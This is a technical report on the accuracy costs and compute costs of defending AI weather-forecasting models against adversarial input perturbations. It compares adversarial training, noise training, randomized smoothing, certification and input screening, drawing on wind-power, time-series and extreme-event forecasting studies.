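Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how adversarial training affects the accuracy of a global weather model. The nearest evidence comes from wind-power forecasting, where adversarial training raised the error on unaltered inputs by 3% for one kind of network and 19% for another. Theory suggests that the loss of accuracy would be small for a small attack budget but could ruin the forecast if the budget were large. Forecasts of rare extremes would probably lose more accuracy than the average score shows.

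Imgrund and colleagues warned that adversarial training might harm AI models' performance relative to traditional forecasting systems. How much a given loss of accuracy matters therefore depends mainly on how far AI models now lead physics-based ones.

### Two wind-power forecasters

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) used both ordinary and adversarial training on two kinds of network. The first was a convolutional network, a design built for images, which forecast Germany's total wind power from maps of forecast wind speed. The maps had 100 by 85 points and covered the five hours up to the time being forecast. The second was an LSTM, a network that reads a time series step by step. It forecast a single wind farm's output for the next eight hours from the past 12 hours of output and the wind speeds forecast for the site.

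The attacker could change each wind speed by at most 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.5 m/s. Heinrich and colleagues used 100 attack steps in both training and testing. Their adversarial training used only altered inputs. The errors below are root mean square errors, as a percentage of installed capacity.

| Network | Training | Error on unaltered inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
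| Germany, from maps | Ordinary | 5.24% | 46.18% |
| Germany, from maps | Adversarial | 6.22% | 7.77% |
| Single wind farm | Ordinary | 12.90% | 15.30% |
| Single wind farm | Adversarial | 13.24% | 14.99% |

Adversarial training looks worthwhile for the German network, which lost one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary days and avoided an error of 46% under attack. Heinrich and colleagues trained it only against attacks designed to raise the error, whatever the resulting forecast, but it also became much more resistant to attacks aimed at a particular false forecast, such as steadily rising power. Some of these targeted attacks still succeeded. The result is mildly encouraging for weather models, because a developer could not train against every false event an attacker might choose.

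For the single wind farms, adversarial training reduced the error under attack by 0.31 points but raised the error on unaltered inputs by 0.34. Heinrich and colleagues think these networks were already behaving correctly. In their example, an attacker who wanted a particular false forecast had to change the wind speeds by up to 20 times the perturbation budget, and the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false power forecast. The network was responding to false wind much as a turbine responds to real wind, so adversarial training had little to correct.

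Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the German network was more vulnerable than the wind-farm network because it has far more inputs, about 40,000 wind speeds compared with a handful. A one-degree global weather analysis has over 100 times as many inputs as the German network. If so, a global model should behave more like the German network, and adversarial training should make it much more robust but noticeably less accurate.

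Part of the German network's loss may come from the fixed-label problem. Heinrich and colleagues chose a budget of 0.5 m/s so that altering the wind speed should never change a turbine's output by more than 10% of its capacity. The real output can change by up to that much, but the training paired the altered wind speeds with the old output. Under attack, the trained network's error rose by only about 1.6 points. The network may have learned to respond less to wind than turbines do. Comparing its response with a turbine's power curve would test this.

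The 19% figure is also imprecise. Heinrich and colleagues trained on eight subsets of the German data, and the error varied among them by more than the one point that adversarial training added, although both versions of the network were trained on the same subsets. The task is also easier than weather forecasting. The network converts a finished wind forecast into power and doesn't take its own output as input, so the experiment can't show whether a small loss at one step would grow over a rollout.

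### Why resisting attack takes accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can exist even in a simple classification problem. Suppose a classifier has one clue that is right 95% of the time and thousands that are each barely better than chance. Together the weak clues may be right almost every time, so a network trained for clean accuracy relies on them. An attacker can push each weak clue slightly the wrong way and reverse the combined result. A network that must withstand this attack has to rely on the strong clue instead, so it is wrong 5% of the time.

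Forecasting is regression, which means predicting a number instead of a class. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give an exact formula for the worst case when the forecast is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights β:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-(x+\delta)^{\top}\beta\big)^2=\big(|y-x^{\top}\beta|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*\big)^2.$$

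The first term on the right is the ordinary error. The second is the furthest an attacker can move the forecast, which is the budget times a measure of the weights' size. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights, which keep the forecast closer to the average.

Statisticians already shrink a model's weights to keep it from fitting noise. Two standard methods are ridge regression, which scales the weights down, and the Lasso, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that adversarial training behaves like the Lasso when the budget caps the change to each input, and like ridge regression when the budget limits the root-mean-square size of the whole change. In a test on data from 442 diabetes patients, adversarial training with a cap on each input gave almost the same weights as the Lasso. The form of the budget therefore affects what a model loses, and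 a cap on each input could remove weakly informative measurements from the model altogether.

One input is enough to see the shrinkage. Let *x* be today's departure from normal, measured in standard deviations, and let tomorrow's be *y* = *x* + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecast is *wx*. Ordinary training gives *w* = 1 and a mean squared error of 0.250, all of it from the noise. If an attacker can move *x* by up to ε, the average worst-case squared error is

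$$s^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,\varepsilon\,w\,s+\varepsilon^2w^2,\qquad s^2=(1-w)^2+0.25,$$

where *s*² is the clean squared error. This agrees with the general expression in Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. The next table gives the weight that makes the worst case smallest.

| Budget ε | Best weight *w* | Clean squared error | Worst-case error with *w* = 1 | Worst-case error with best *w* |
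|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.957 | 0.252 | 0.340 | 0.338 |
| 0.3 | 0.855 | 0.271 | 0.579 | 0.550 |

At ε = 0.3, a departure of 10 units produces a forecast of about 8.6. The squared error on clean inputs rises by 8% (4% in root-mean-square terms), while the worst-case error falls by only 5%. This resembles the wind-farm result. If a forecast already responds correctly to a single input, adversarial training can only make it respond too little.

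The loss of clean accuracy grows much faster than the budget ε. Tripling ε from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the loss 11 times as large, because the clean error hardly changes when the weight moves a short way from the value that minimizes it. Once ε exceeds about 1.12, the best weight under adversarial training is zero, and the forecast is always the long-term average. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that every linear regression has such a threshold.

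A developer can avoid much of the loss in accuracy and still keep most of the protection. Javanmard and colleagues study a weighted sum of the clean and the worst-case error. With equal weights at ε = 0.3, the example gives *w* = 0.916, which keeps 83% of the reduction in worst-case error with a third of the loss in clean accuracy. TRADES, a widely used training method for image classifiers, similarly adds to the training loss on clean images a weighted penalty for any difference between the outputs for the clean and the altered image. Heinrich and colleagues trained on altered inputs only, so the German network's loss in accuracy might have been less than 19% with a mixture of clean and altered inputs.

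### Many inputs

More inputs can make the trade-off far worse. Suppose the same signal is spread over 100 independent inputs, each with a weight of 0.1. Ordinary training still has a clean squared error of 0.250, but an attacker who can move every input by 0.1 can move the forecast by 1.0 instead of 0.1. Adversarial training then cuts each weight from 0.1 to about 0.017, which raises the clean squared error to 0.93, compared with 1.25 for forecasting the average every day.

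The German network lost far less accuracy, even though it had about 40,000 inputs and a larger cap, probably because wind speeds at neighbouring points are strongly correlated. If 100 inputs have nearly the same value, a forecast can use their average, and an attacker who moves each by 0.1 moves the average by only 0.1. An ordinary network may also give large weights of opposite sign to neighbouring points, which improves accuracy slightly on clean data but makes the network much more vulnerable to attack. Removing those weights would eliminate much of that vulnerability with little loss of accuracy.

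Neighbouring values in a weather analysis are similar too, so this is a reason for optimism about weather models. But some differences between neighbours are essential to a forecast. Wind blows in response to differences in pressure, and a front is a sharp change in temperature over a short distance. A model that learned to rely only on broad averages would lose the detail that separates a storm from a breezy day. How much of a model's skill depends on fine differences has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the linear theory.

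The 8.6 figure also can't serve as an estimate for GraphCast or GenCast. A linear forecast has to use the same weights in every situation, but a neural network can become less sensitive where an attack exploits a fault in the model and stay sensitive where the atmosphere itself is sensitive. That would make the loss of accuracy smaller. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) says only that its results may also be relevant in many nonlinear cases.

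### Would more data remove the loss?

For image classifiers, extra training images recovered much of the lost clean accuracy, and some theory supports this. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) constructs a regression problem whose correct curve looks like a staircase. With few training points, the robustly trained model had a larger clean error than the ordinary one, and the gap narrowed as the sample grew. The extra points don't need known answers. In robust self-training, the developer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label new inputs, and adds them to the robust model's training data. In the simplest staircase problem, this mostly removed the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

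Javanmard and colleagues, by contrast, find that in their linear problem the trade-off remains even with unlimited data and computing. The two findings are compatible because they make different assumptions about whether the attacker's changes affect the right answer. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* and its sequel, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), deal with changes that a correct model should ignore, so a model can be both accurate and robust if it has enough data. Javanmard and colleagues let the attacker change inputs that do affect the answer, as in the one-input example above, where *w* = 1 is best on clean inputs but too large under attack, however much data is available.

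A weather model would face both changes that the atmosphere would damp out and changes that it would amplify. More data should help only with the first kind, so the loss of accuracy depends partly on what the right label is for a changed input. If a physics-based model confirmed that the GenCast attack mostly exploits faults in GenCast, most of the accuracy lost by defending against it could in principle be avoided.

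Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Javanmard and colleagues find that it does so in linear regression when the model has more weights than training examples, but lowers accuracy when data are plentiful. With too little data, ordinary training fits noise, and adversarial training prevents some of this by shrinking the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues find that, for a linear model with more weights than examples, every perturbation budget below a certain threshold gives the same solution, which is the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly. Howe and colleagues find that adversarially trained language models usually keep or improve their accuracy on unaltered text.

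It is unclear whether weather models are short of data in this sense. A linear model with a separate weight for each of GenCast's 10 million input values would have far too little data with about 60,000 six-hourly training states. But a weather network reuses its weights across the globe, so each state provides thousands of local examples, which suggests that data may not be so scarce. A developer could test this by training a small model such as ArchesWeather on 10 and then 40 years of data, with and without adversarial training, and checking whether the gap in clean accuracy between the two training methods narrows with more data.

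### What shrinkage would do to extremes

An average score can hide what happens to rare events. In the one-input example, the outcome exceeds 3 units on about 365 of 100,000 days. The ordinary forecast exceeds 3 units on only about 135 of those 100,000 days, because it leaves out the noise. The adversarially trained forecast with ε = 0.3 does so on about 23. Adversarial training therefore raises typical error by 4% but cuts the number of extreme forecasts to about a sixth.

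AI models that give a single forecast already have this weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The records are the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each month at each land grid point outside Antarctica. In 2020 the weather broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind, counting every point and time separately.

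The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute it to the models' inability to extrapolate, and expect ensemble AI models to have similar problems.

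Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Beyond the record*. They point instead to the averaging that comes from training on squared error. Even a perfect forecast of the average will look too mild on cases selected because they turned out extreme, and the more extreme the cases, the larger the apparent shortfall. They also found that for temperature records in 2020, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged against ERA5 but larger errors when judged against ECMWF's own analyses. For the intensity of wind records, HRES did better against both references.

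In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced much of the disagreement to the choice of score. Zhang also led the original study. HRES tended to do better when they scored only the extremes that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. The AI models' errors were mostly missed extremes, and HRES's were mostly false alarms.

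Whatever the cause, adversarial training would push in the direction in which these models already err. A developer could miss this by choosing the wrong score:

- One of the weighted scores that Biegert and colleagues examined penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. A model that forecasts too few extremes gets off lightly.
- Another, the potential CRPS, recalibrates each model's forecasts before scoring them. On a version of it that focuses on extremes, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) ranks GraphCast and FuXi ahead of HRES in most settings. In the one-input example, the ordinary potential CRPS would be the same for *w* = 1 and *w* = 0.855, because the recalibration uses only the order of the forecasts. The score would show no loss at all.

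In that example, recalibrating the shrunken forecast by dividing it by 0.855 restores the missing extremes, but it also brings back the original forecast, with all its sensitivity to attack.

Ensemble models should be less affected, because they can give an extreme some probability even when the average forecast is mild. In the example, when *x* is 3, an ensemble centred on the ordinary forecast gives a 50% chance of exceeding 3 units. An ensemble centred on the shrunken forecast, with a spread that matches its own typical error, gives 20%. This is a serious loss, but a 20% chance may still be enough for a warning, while the single shrunken forecast of 2.6 gives no warning.

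Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data and mention that FourCastNet was better at forecasting tropical cyclones when its training data included them. The simulated extremes could also be used as extra data for adversarial training.

### The lead over physics-based models

Recent AI ensemble models have an advantage over physics-based forecasts that adversarial training could reduce. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts over land for 2022: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They used a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the local record, and scored every case, whether or not the record was broken. All four AI models beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time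 tested. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also find that AI ensembles do better on record heat, and confirm this with weather station measurements.

The table shows how much of the leads from Van Velthoven and colleagues would remain if adversarial training raised the AI models' scores by the same percentage as it raised the errors of the two wind-power networks. A negative number means the AI model would have fallen behind.

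| Records | AI lead now | After a 3% loss | After a 19% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18 to 34% | 16 to 33% | 3 to 22% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2 to 10% | −1 to 8% | −16 to −7% |
| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34 to 41% | 32 to 39% | 21 to 29% |
| Cold, 10 days ahead | 9 to 17% | 6 to 15% | −8 to 1% |

With the smaller loss, the AI models would keep nearly all of their lead. With the larger one, they would keep some of it in two-day forecasts and almost none in ten-day forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues' worry would then be justified only for long forecasts. The two percentages come from a different task and a different measure of error, and shrinkage would probably affect records more than ordinary weather, so the last column could be too optimistic.

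The AI models have less margin for lost accuracy on wind. In two-day forecasts of wind records, three of them beat the physics-based ensemble by 16 to 19%, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Across all wind forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast were already about 19% worse than the ensemble.

Some of the lead on extremes also comes from fewer false alarms. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from cases where no record was set. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored its full forecasts only on the records that were set, it was 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble. An adversarially trained model that forecast fewer extremes could keep much of such a lead while missing more of the extremes that occur.

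The choice of reference can change the comparison by more than 19%. The three models trained only on ERA5 beat the physics-based ensemble on two-day temperature when scored against ERA5, but were 43% to 61% worse when scored against ECMWF's analyses. WeatherNext 2, which Google DeepMind fine-tuned on those analyses, was 31% better. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, a developer would have to compare the defended model with the same model trained ordinarily, score both against the same reference, and report results for records separately from the average.

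## Can a model be made more robust with less training?

A developer can probably make a model more robust with less training by attacking only some of the training examples, near the end of training. For U-Cast, the low-compute ensemble model, this could add as little as 15% to 30% to the ordinary training compute. Adding random noise to the inputs takes even less compute and has helped small models that forecast traffic and electricity use. But its protection weakens as the number of inputs grows, and a global weather analysis has millions. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures as a defence for a global weather model.

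### Attacking only at the end of training

U-Cast's training shows how much a short last stage can change a model. Rühling Cachay and colleagues first trained the network for 100 passes through the data to give a single forecast, then for 8 more to turn it into an ensemble model. The last stage took 1.2 of the 8.2 H200-days, or 15% of the computing, although each update needed two forecasts instead of one. PARADIS's rollout stage took a similar share.

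Adversarial fine-tuning uses attacks only in a stage like this. The table shows the estimated extra computing for U-Cast, assuming each attack step through one network call takes as much computing as an ordinary update.

| Attack in the last stage | Examples attacked | Extra H200-days | Share of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, one call | All | 1.2 | 15% |
| 10 steps, one call | All | 12 | 146% |
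| 10 steps, one call | 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 50 steps, two-day forecast | 1 in 100 | 2.4 | 29% |

Ten attack steps on every example throughout training would add 1,000% to training compute. The last row uses as many attack steps as the published attack on GenCast, on roughly 4,800 examples. That is nearly five times as many attacked examples as Howe and colleagues generated for their language models, but weather forecasting is a far harder task.

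Rühling Cachay and colleagues ran the last stage of training four times from the same saved weights to get four slightly different networks. A developer could run that stage with four different attack budgets to look for a good one without repeating the first 100 passes.

It's less clear that a short stage of adversarial fine-tuning would be enough. By the time it starts, the network already relies on the patterns that the attack exploits, and fine-tuning may fix only the weaknesses that the search finds. To check, a developer would have to attack the finished model with a longer search, and at places and variables that weren't targeted in training.

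Searching for perturbations on a coarse grid would save more compute. A 1.5-degree grid has about one thirty-sixth as many points as a quarter-degree grid, so if the compute per call is proportional to the number of points, ten attack steps on the coarse grid use less than a third of the compute of one call on the fine grid. The developer would then interpolate the perturbation to the fine grid and train the full model on it. This could work for broad patterns, but FABLE puts most of its changes into fine detail, which a coarse grid can't represent, so the model wouldn't be trained against those changes.

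Another option is to freeze the trained network and adjust only a small set of added weights. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) uses this approach to help image classifiers handle noisy inputs. It saves memory because the frozen weights need no gradients. It saves little computation when there are many attack steps, because computing each gradient still requires a backward pass through the whole network. By the operation count from image classifiers, an update with ten attack steps takes 22 units of computation instead of 23. The more useful advantage may be that a weather service could remove the added weights if the forecasts got worse.

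### Why tolerating random noise proves little

FourCastNet is fairly robust to random noise. Its developers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 scaled units to every input value, and the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast from the unaltered input. Arif and colleagues contrast this with their own attack, which steered the forecast towards the weather of a different day.

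The comparison is unfair because their first attack had no size limit, and averaging many noisy forecasts hides how far each one moved. A fair comparison would probably still show the same contrast because of the number of inputs.

FourCastNet takes in 20 variables at 721 by 1,440 grid points, or about 20.8 million values, so we can treat its input as one point in a space with that many dimensions. Random noise mostly moves that point in directions that hardly affect the forecast for one city, while an attacker can put the whole change into the direction that affects it most. With the same total change, the attacker affects that forecast about √20,800,000, or 4,600, times as much as the noise does. The attacker could therefore match the effect of the noise with a change of less than 0.0001 per value.

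The same arithmetic limits noise training, in which the developer adds fresh random noise to each training input and keeps the old answer. It needs no extra network calls, so it costs almost nothing. For small noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+\sigma z)-y\|^2\approx\|f(x)-y\|^2+\sigma^2\|J_f\|_F^2,$$

leaving out a term for curvature. Here *z* is standard random noise, *J*<sub>*f*</sub> is the matrix of derivatives of the forecast with respect to the inputs, and the last factor is the sum of its squared entries. Noise training therefore penalises sensitivity.

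For a forecast of one number with gradient *g*, the penalty is σ²‖*g*‖². An attacker who changes *n* inputs by a typical amount ε can shift that forecast by ε√*n*‖*g*‖, the square of which is *n*ε²‖*g*‖². When σ equals ε, the penalty is therefore *n* times smaller than the squared shift. For GenCast, which has 10 million inputs, the noise would need to be about 3,200 times as large as the attacker's changes for the two to match.

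Noise made of broad, smooth patterns would work better, because there are fewer independent patterns to cover. With 1,000 patterns, the factor falls from 3,200 to about 32. But training would protect the model only against changes made from those patterns, and an attacker could choose others.

### Noise training on small forecasters

Forecasters with few inputs avoid most of this problem, and noise training has worked fairly well for them. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested it on DeepAR, a network that forecasts a single series, such as an exchange rate, from its own past. The researchers multiplied each past value by a random factor with a standard deviation of 10%. The noise-trained networks tended to do much better at every attack strength. They also tended to be more accurate on unaltered data, which surprised the researchers.

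Liu, Park and colleagues (2022) compared noise training with adversarial training in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*. Their network forecast ten related series together, and the attacker could alter only series other than the ones being forecast. For adversarial training, they used a second network that learns to produce harmful changes while the forecaster learns to resist them, which avoids a fresh search for every example. If each network takes one update per round, a round takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary update.

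The table gives their error score for probabilistic forecasts, where lower is better. The widest attack is the one that could alter the most series.

| Data | Ordinary training | Noise training | Noise training and smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, widest attack | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.285 | 0.229 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
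| Electricity, widest attack | 0.828 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.750 |

On the traffic data, noise training gave better forecasts on ordinary days, but only adversarial training kept forecasts accurate under the widest attack. On the electricity data, none of the defenses helped much. Results were less consistent under a second kind of attack, which picks the series to alter at random. When it altered a single electricity series, all three defended networks did worse than the undefended one.

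Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unaltered data here, by 19% on traffic and about 25% on electricity, whereas it reduced the German wind-power network's accuracy. The results may differ because the undefended network here was fitting noise in its training data.

### The noise inside ensemble models

FGN and AIFS-CRPS use random noise for a different purpose. According to Rühling Cachay and colleagues, both models feed random vectors into the network's intermediate layers, so that the same analysis gives a different forecast each time. Training with the CRPS favors forecasts that spread by the right amount. The noise is not added to the analysis, and the models are not trained to give the same forecast from two slightly different analyses, so there's no particular reason to expect the noise to make them more robust.

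The 2025 attack studies did not include FGN or AIFS-CRPS, so the closest evidence comes from GenCast, which also draws fresh noise for each forecast. Imgrund and colleagues say this randomness made their attack harder to construct. They drew new noise at every attack step so that the final perturbation worked for most draws. An attack on FGN or AIFS-CRPS would probably be easier to compute, because each time step takes one network call and the attacker would not need to approximate 40 denoising steps.

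### Penalising sensitivity directly

Instead of relying on noise, a developer can add the penalty to the loss:

$$L=\|f(x)-y\|^2+\lambda\,\|J_f(x)\|_F^2.$$

The setting λ controls how much accuracy to trade for lower sensitivity. For GenCast, *J*<sub>*f*</sub> would have about 5 million rows and 10 million columns, far too many entries to compute. The developer can instead estimate the penalty by taking one random combination of the outputs, calculating its gradient with respect to the input, and squaring the gradient's length. This roughly doubles the computation for an update, about the same increase as one attack step adds.

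Like training on the old label, the penalty discourages correct responses to real changes in the atmosphere. Weather services that compute singular vectors already have a linear approximation of their physics-based model, and a developer could use it to penalise only the difference between the network's response and the physical model's. This would avoid penalising correct responses, but it would require running the linear approximation during training.

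A stricter method limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest number *K* for which

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le K\,\|\delta\|$$

holds for every input and every change. A known *K* gives a guarantee against all attacks, including ones that nobody has thought of. But Yoon and colleagues describe earlier defences of this kind as confined to networks of moderate size, and Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, also say that such analysis scales poorly to deep networks.

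Weather forecasting adds a further difficulty, because a rollout applies the network many times and the limit compounds at each step. In the ICON experiment, tiny differences in wind grew several hundredfold in three days. To reproduce 300-fold growth over twelve six-hour steps, a network needs a *K* of at least 1.6. Over the 60 steps of a 15-day forecast, the same *K* permits more than a trillion-fold growth, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful. With a *K* of 1, differences between forecasts cannot grow, so an ensemble that starts from slightly different analyses would never spread apart.

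### Averaging over noisy inputs

Randomised smoothing works on a model that has already been trained. The weather service makes *N* copies of the analysis, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on every copy and averages the forecasts. With enough copies, the result approaches

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+e)\big],\qquad e\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

A harmful pattern that depends on exact input values tends to lose its effect in the noise.

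*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested smoothing with 20 noisy copies of each input on networks that predict where a vehicle will go next. On data from German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 m raised one network's average error from 0.12 m to 4.99 m, and smoothing reduced it to 1.41 m. Training the network with noise as well reduced the error under attack to 0.49 m.

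They conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy on unaltered data only slightly, if at all. That is true in most of their tests, but this network's error on unaltered data nearly tripled, from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. The attack also seems to have targeted the unsmoothed network. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could average the gradient over noisy copies too, and would probably do more harm.

One of their findings may carry over to weather. They added noise either to the vehicle's recorded positions or to its acceleration and steering. The second method keeps the noisy path drivable. For a second network on the roundabout data, noise in the positions nearly tripled the ordinary error, while noise in the acceleration and steering slightly reduced it. In a weather analysis, independent noise at every grid point would likewise upset the balance between wind and pressure. Noise that respects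 this balance should reduce accuracy less.

Averaging also distorts forecasts of storms. Suppose 20 forecasts each contain a cyclone with 40 m/s winds, but the noise shifts its position, so a given town has 40 m/s winds in five forecasts and 10 m/s winds in the other fifteen. The average for the town is 17.5 m/s, which none of the forecasts predicted. Some versions of smoothing take the median instead, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes. The median for the town is 10 m/s, so the cyclone disappears from the town's forecast.

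Yoon and colleagues avoid this by keeping every noisy run as a separate ensemble member instead of averaging the runs. In the example, this would give the town a 25% chance of 40 m/s. A service that already runs a 50-member ensemble could add different noise to each member with almost no extra computation. Smoothing then makes the forecast less certain but doesn't blur the individual storms.

### What smoothing can guarantee

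Smoothing became popular because it comes with a proof. For a forecast of a single number, let *C* be the variance of the model's output across the noisy copies, and let τ be the largest shift that the weather service will accept. Zhang and Frank prove that no change shorter than

$$R=\sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\tau^2}{C}\right)}$$

can move the smoothed forecast by τ or more. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the noisy forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 °C and the service accepts a shift of 2 °C, then *R* is 1.27σ.

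They also get a tighter result by measuring the length of the smoothed forecast's gradient, *G*. The largest possible shift is then

$$\Delta(R)=\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}+R\,G.$$

With σ and *C* both equal to 1 and a change of length 0.5, the first method allows a shift of 0.53. If *G* is 0.3, the second allows only 0.33. The second method improves on the first most when the smoothed forecast responds weakly to its input.

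Both formulas limit how far the forecast can move, but neither ensures that it is right. A smoothed model could therefore get an excellent guarantee by ignoring a real change in the weather. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also cites several results that point to a built-in trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

The large number of inputs is a bigger problem here than anywhere else. The GenCast attack changed 10 million values, each by about 7% of the background error on the more likely reading of its noise cap. The length of that change is 0.07 × √10,000,000, or about 221 background errors. With *R* equal to 1.27σ, a guarantee against it would require noise 174 times as large as the background error. Even if the noisy forecasts varied by only a thousandth of the accepted shift, the noise would have to be 60 times the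 background error. If that error is 1 °C, the service would be adding 60 °C of noise at every grid point, which would erase the analysis.

Under the smaller interpretation of the cap, noise of two to six times the background error would be enough. Using that much noise is conceivable, because FourCastNet's average forecast tolerates noise of roughly 6 °C in surface temperature. Whether a guarantee against that attack is conceivable therefore depends on the disputed meaning of one percentage in the GenCast study.

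Liu and colleagues' guarantee covers a forecast of many series at once, and it weakens further as the number of series *d* grows. It limits the change in any joint probability to √*d*‖δ‖/σ, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change to the input. The factor √*d* is about 3 for their ten series and over 2,200 for the 5 million values in a one-degree weather state.

A guarantee also needs many model runs, because the service has to estimate *C* and *G* from samples. The error in an average of *N* runs is the spread of the forecasts divided by √*N*. Twenty runs leave an error of 22% of the spread, and reducing it to 1% takes 10,000 runs. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time this sampling takes the method's main weakness. U-Cast takes about two seconds for a 60-step forecast, so 10,000 runs would take about five and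 a half hours on one processor. A weather centre could spread the runs over many processors, so for a fast model the running time is a smaller obstacle than the noise.

Imgrund and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no certifiably robust weather model was available yet, and none seems to have appeared since. Zhang and Frank tested their 2026 method on a network that estimates a single number, the angle by which an image of a handwritten digit is rotated. This is a much smaller problem than a two-week weather rollout, which has millions of outputs.

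### Cleaning the input first

A weather service could instead put a second network in front of the forecasting model to remove harmful changes to the input. In denoised smoothing, the service adds random noise to the input, the second network removes as much of the noise as it can, and the unchanged forecasting model makes its forecast from the result. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* presents this as a way to use smoothing without training the forecasting model from scratch.

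The cleaning network processes the analysis once per forecast, not at every time step. A diffusion model that does this in 40 calls would add about 3% to the 1,200 calls in a 15-day GenCast forecast. For a forecasting model that needs only 60 calls, it would add two-thirds.

An attacker who knows about the cleaning can compute the gradient through both networks. If the cleaner uses many random steps, that gradient takes a lot of computation and is unreliable, so a simple attack may fail. GenCast's own denoising causes the same problem. Older attacks on it mostly failed, but Imgrund and colleagues succeeded by approximating the gradient better. A developer would therefore have to test a cleaner against attacks designed to get past it.

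Even a very good cleaner might miss some harmful changes. Ueyama and colleagues used plausible-looking changes to remove most of the rain from GenCast's forecasts, and a network that has learned what normal weather looks like would probably not correct those changes. It might be more likely to wrongly correct a real storm stronger than any in its training data, so a developer should first run the cleaner on unaltered analyses of record-breaking events and check that the storms are still there.

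## What protection can be added outside the model?

Weather services can make an attack harder without retraining the model. The most useful measures are to always run a physics-based forecast alongside the AI one and to protect the data that both use. Statistical tests on the input look much weaker. By one calculation, even a test with ideal information would catch only about 3% of attacks on GenCast. None of these measures makes the model less sensitive, but some would work better with a less sensitive model because the attacker would have to make larger changes to the input.

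### Testing the input for added noise

Weather centres already screen incoming measurements. Imgrund and colleagues describe hand-written rules that check whether a reading fits its neighbours in space and time and lies within a reasonable range of the best available estimate. The rules are meant to catch broken instruments and ordinary errors, and a change much smaller than ordinary error passes these checks. The researchers therefore asked whether a more sensitive test would do better.

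Imgrund and colleagues chose a chi-square test, which raises an alarm when the errors in an analysis vary more than natural error and chance would explain. They assumed that the natural variance never changes and that the defender knows it exactly. They took the smallest noise that produced each extreme forecast and calculated how often the test would detect it. The detection rate was 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain.

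These rates depend heavily on how many false alarms the defender will accept, which Imgrund and colleagues don't state. With 5 million values in an analysis, chance moves the measured variance by about 0.06%. The extreme wind attacks needed an average noise increase of 0.08%, which on the more likely reading of their figures raises the variance by 0.16%. The table shows how well the test would then perform, assuming independent errors and four analyses a day.

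| False alarms accepted | Wind attack, 0.08% more noise | Rain attack, 0.05% more noise | Wind attack, if it needed 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 a year | 58% | 23% | over 99% |
| 3 in two years | 29% | 7% | 98% |
| 1 in 68 years | 4% | 0.4% | 79% |

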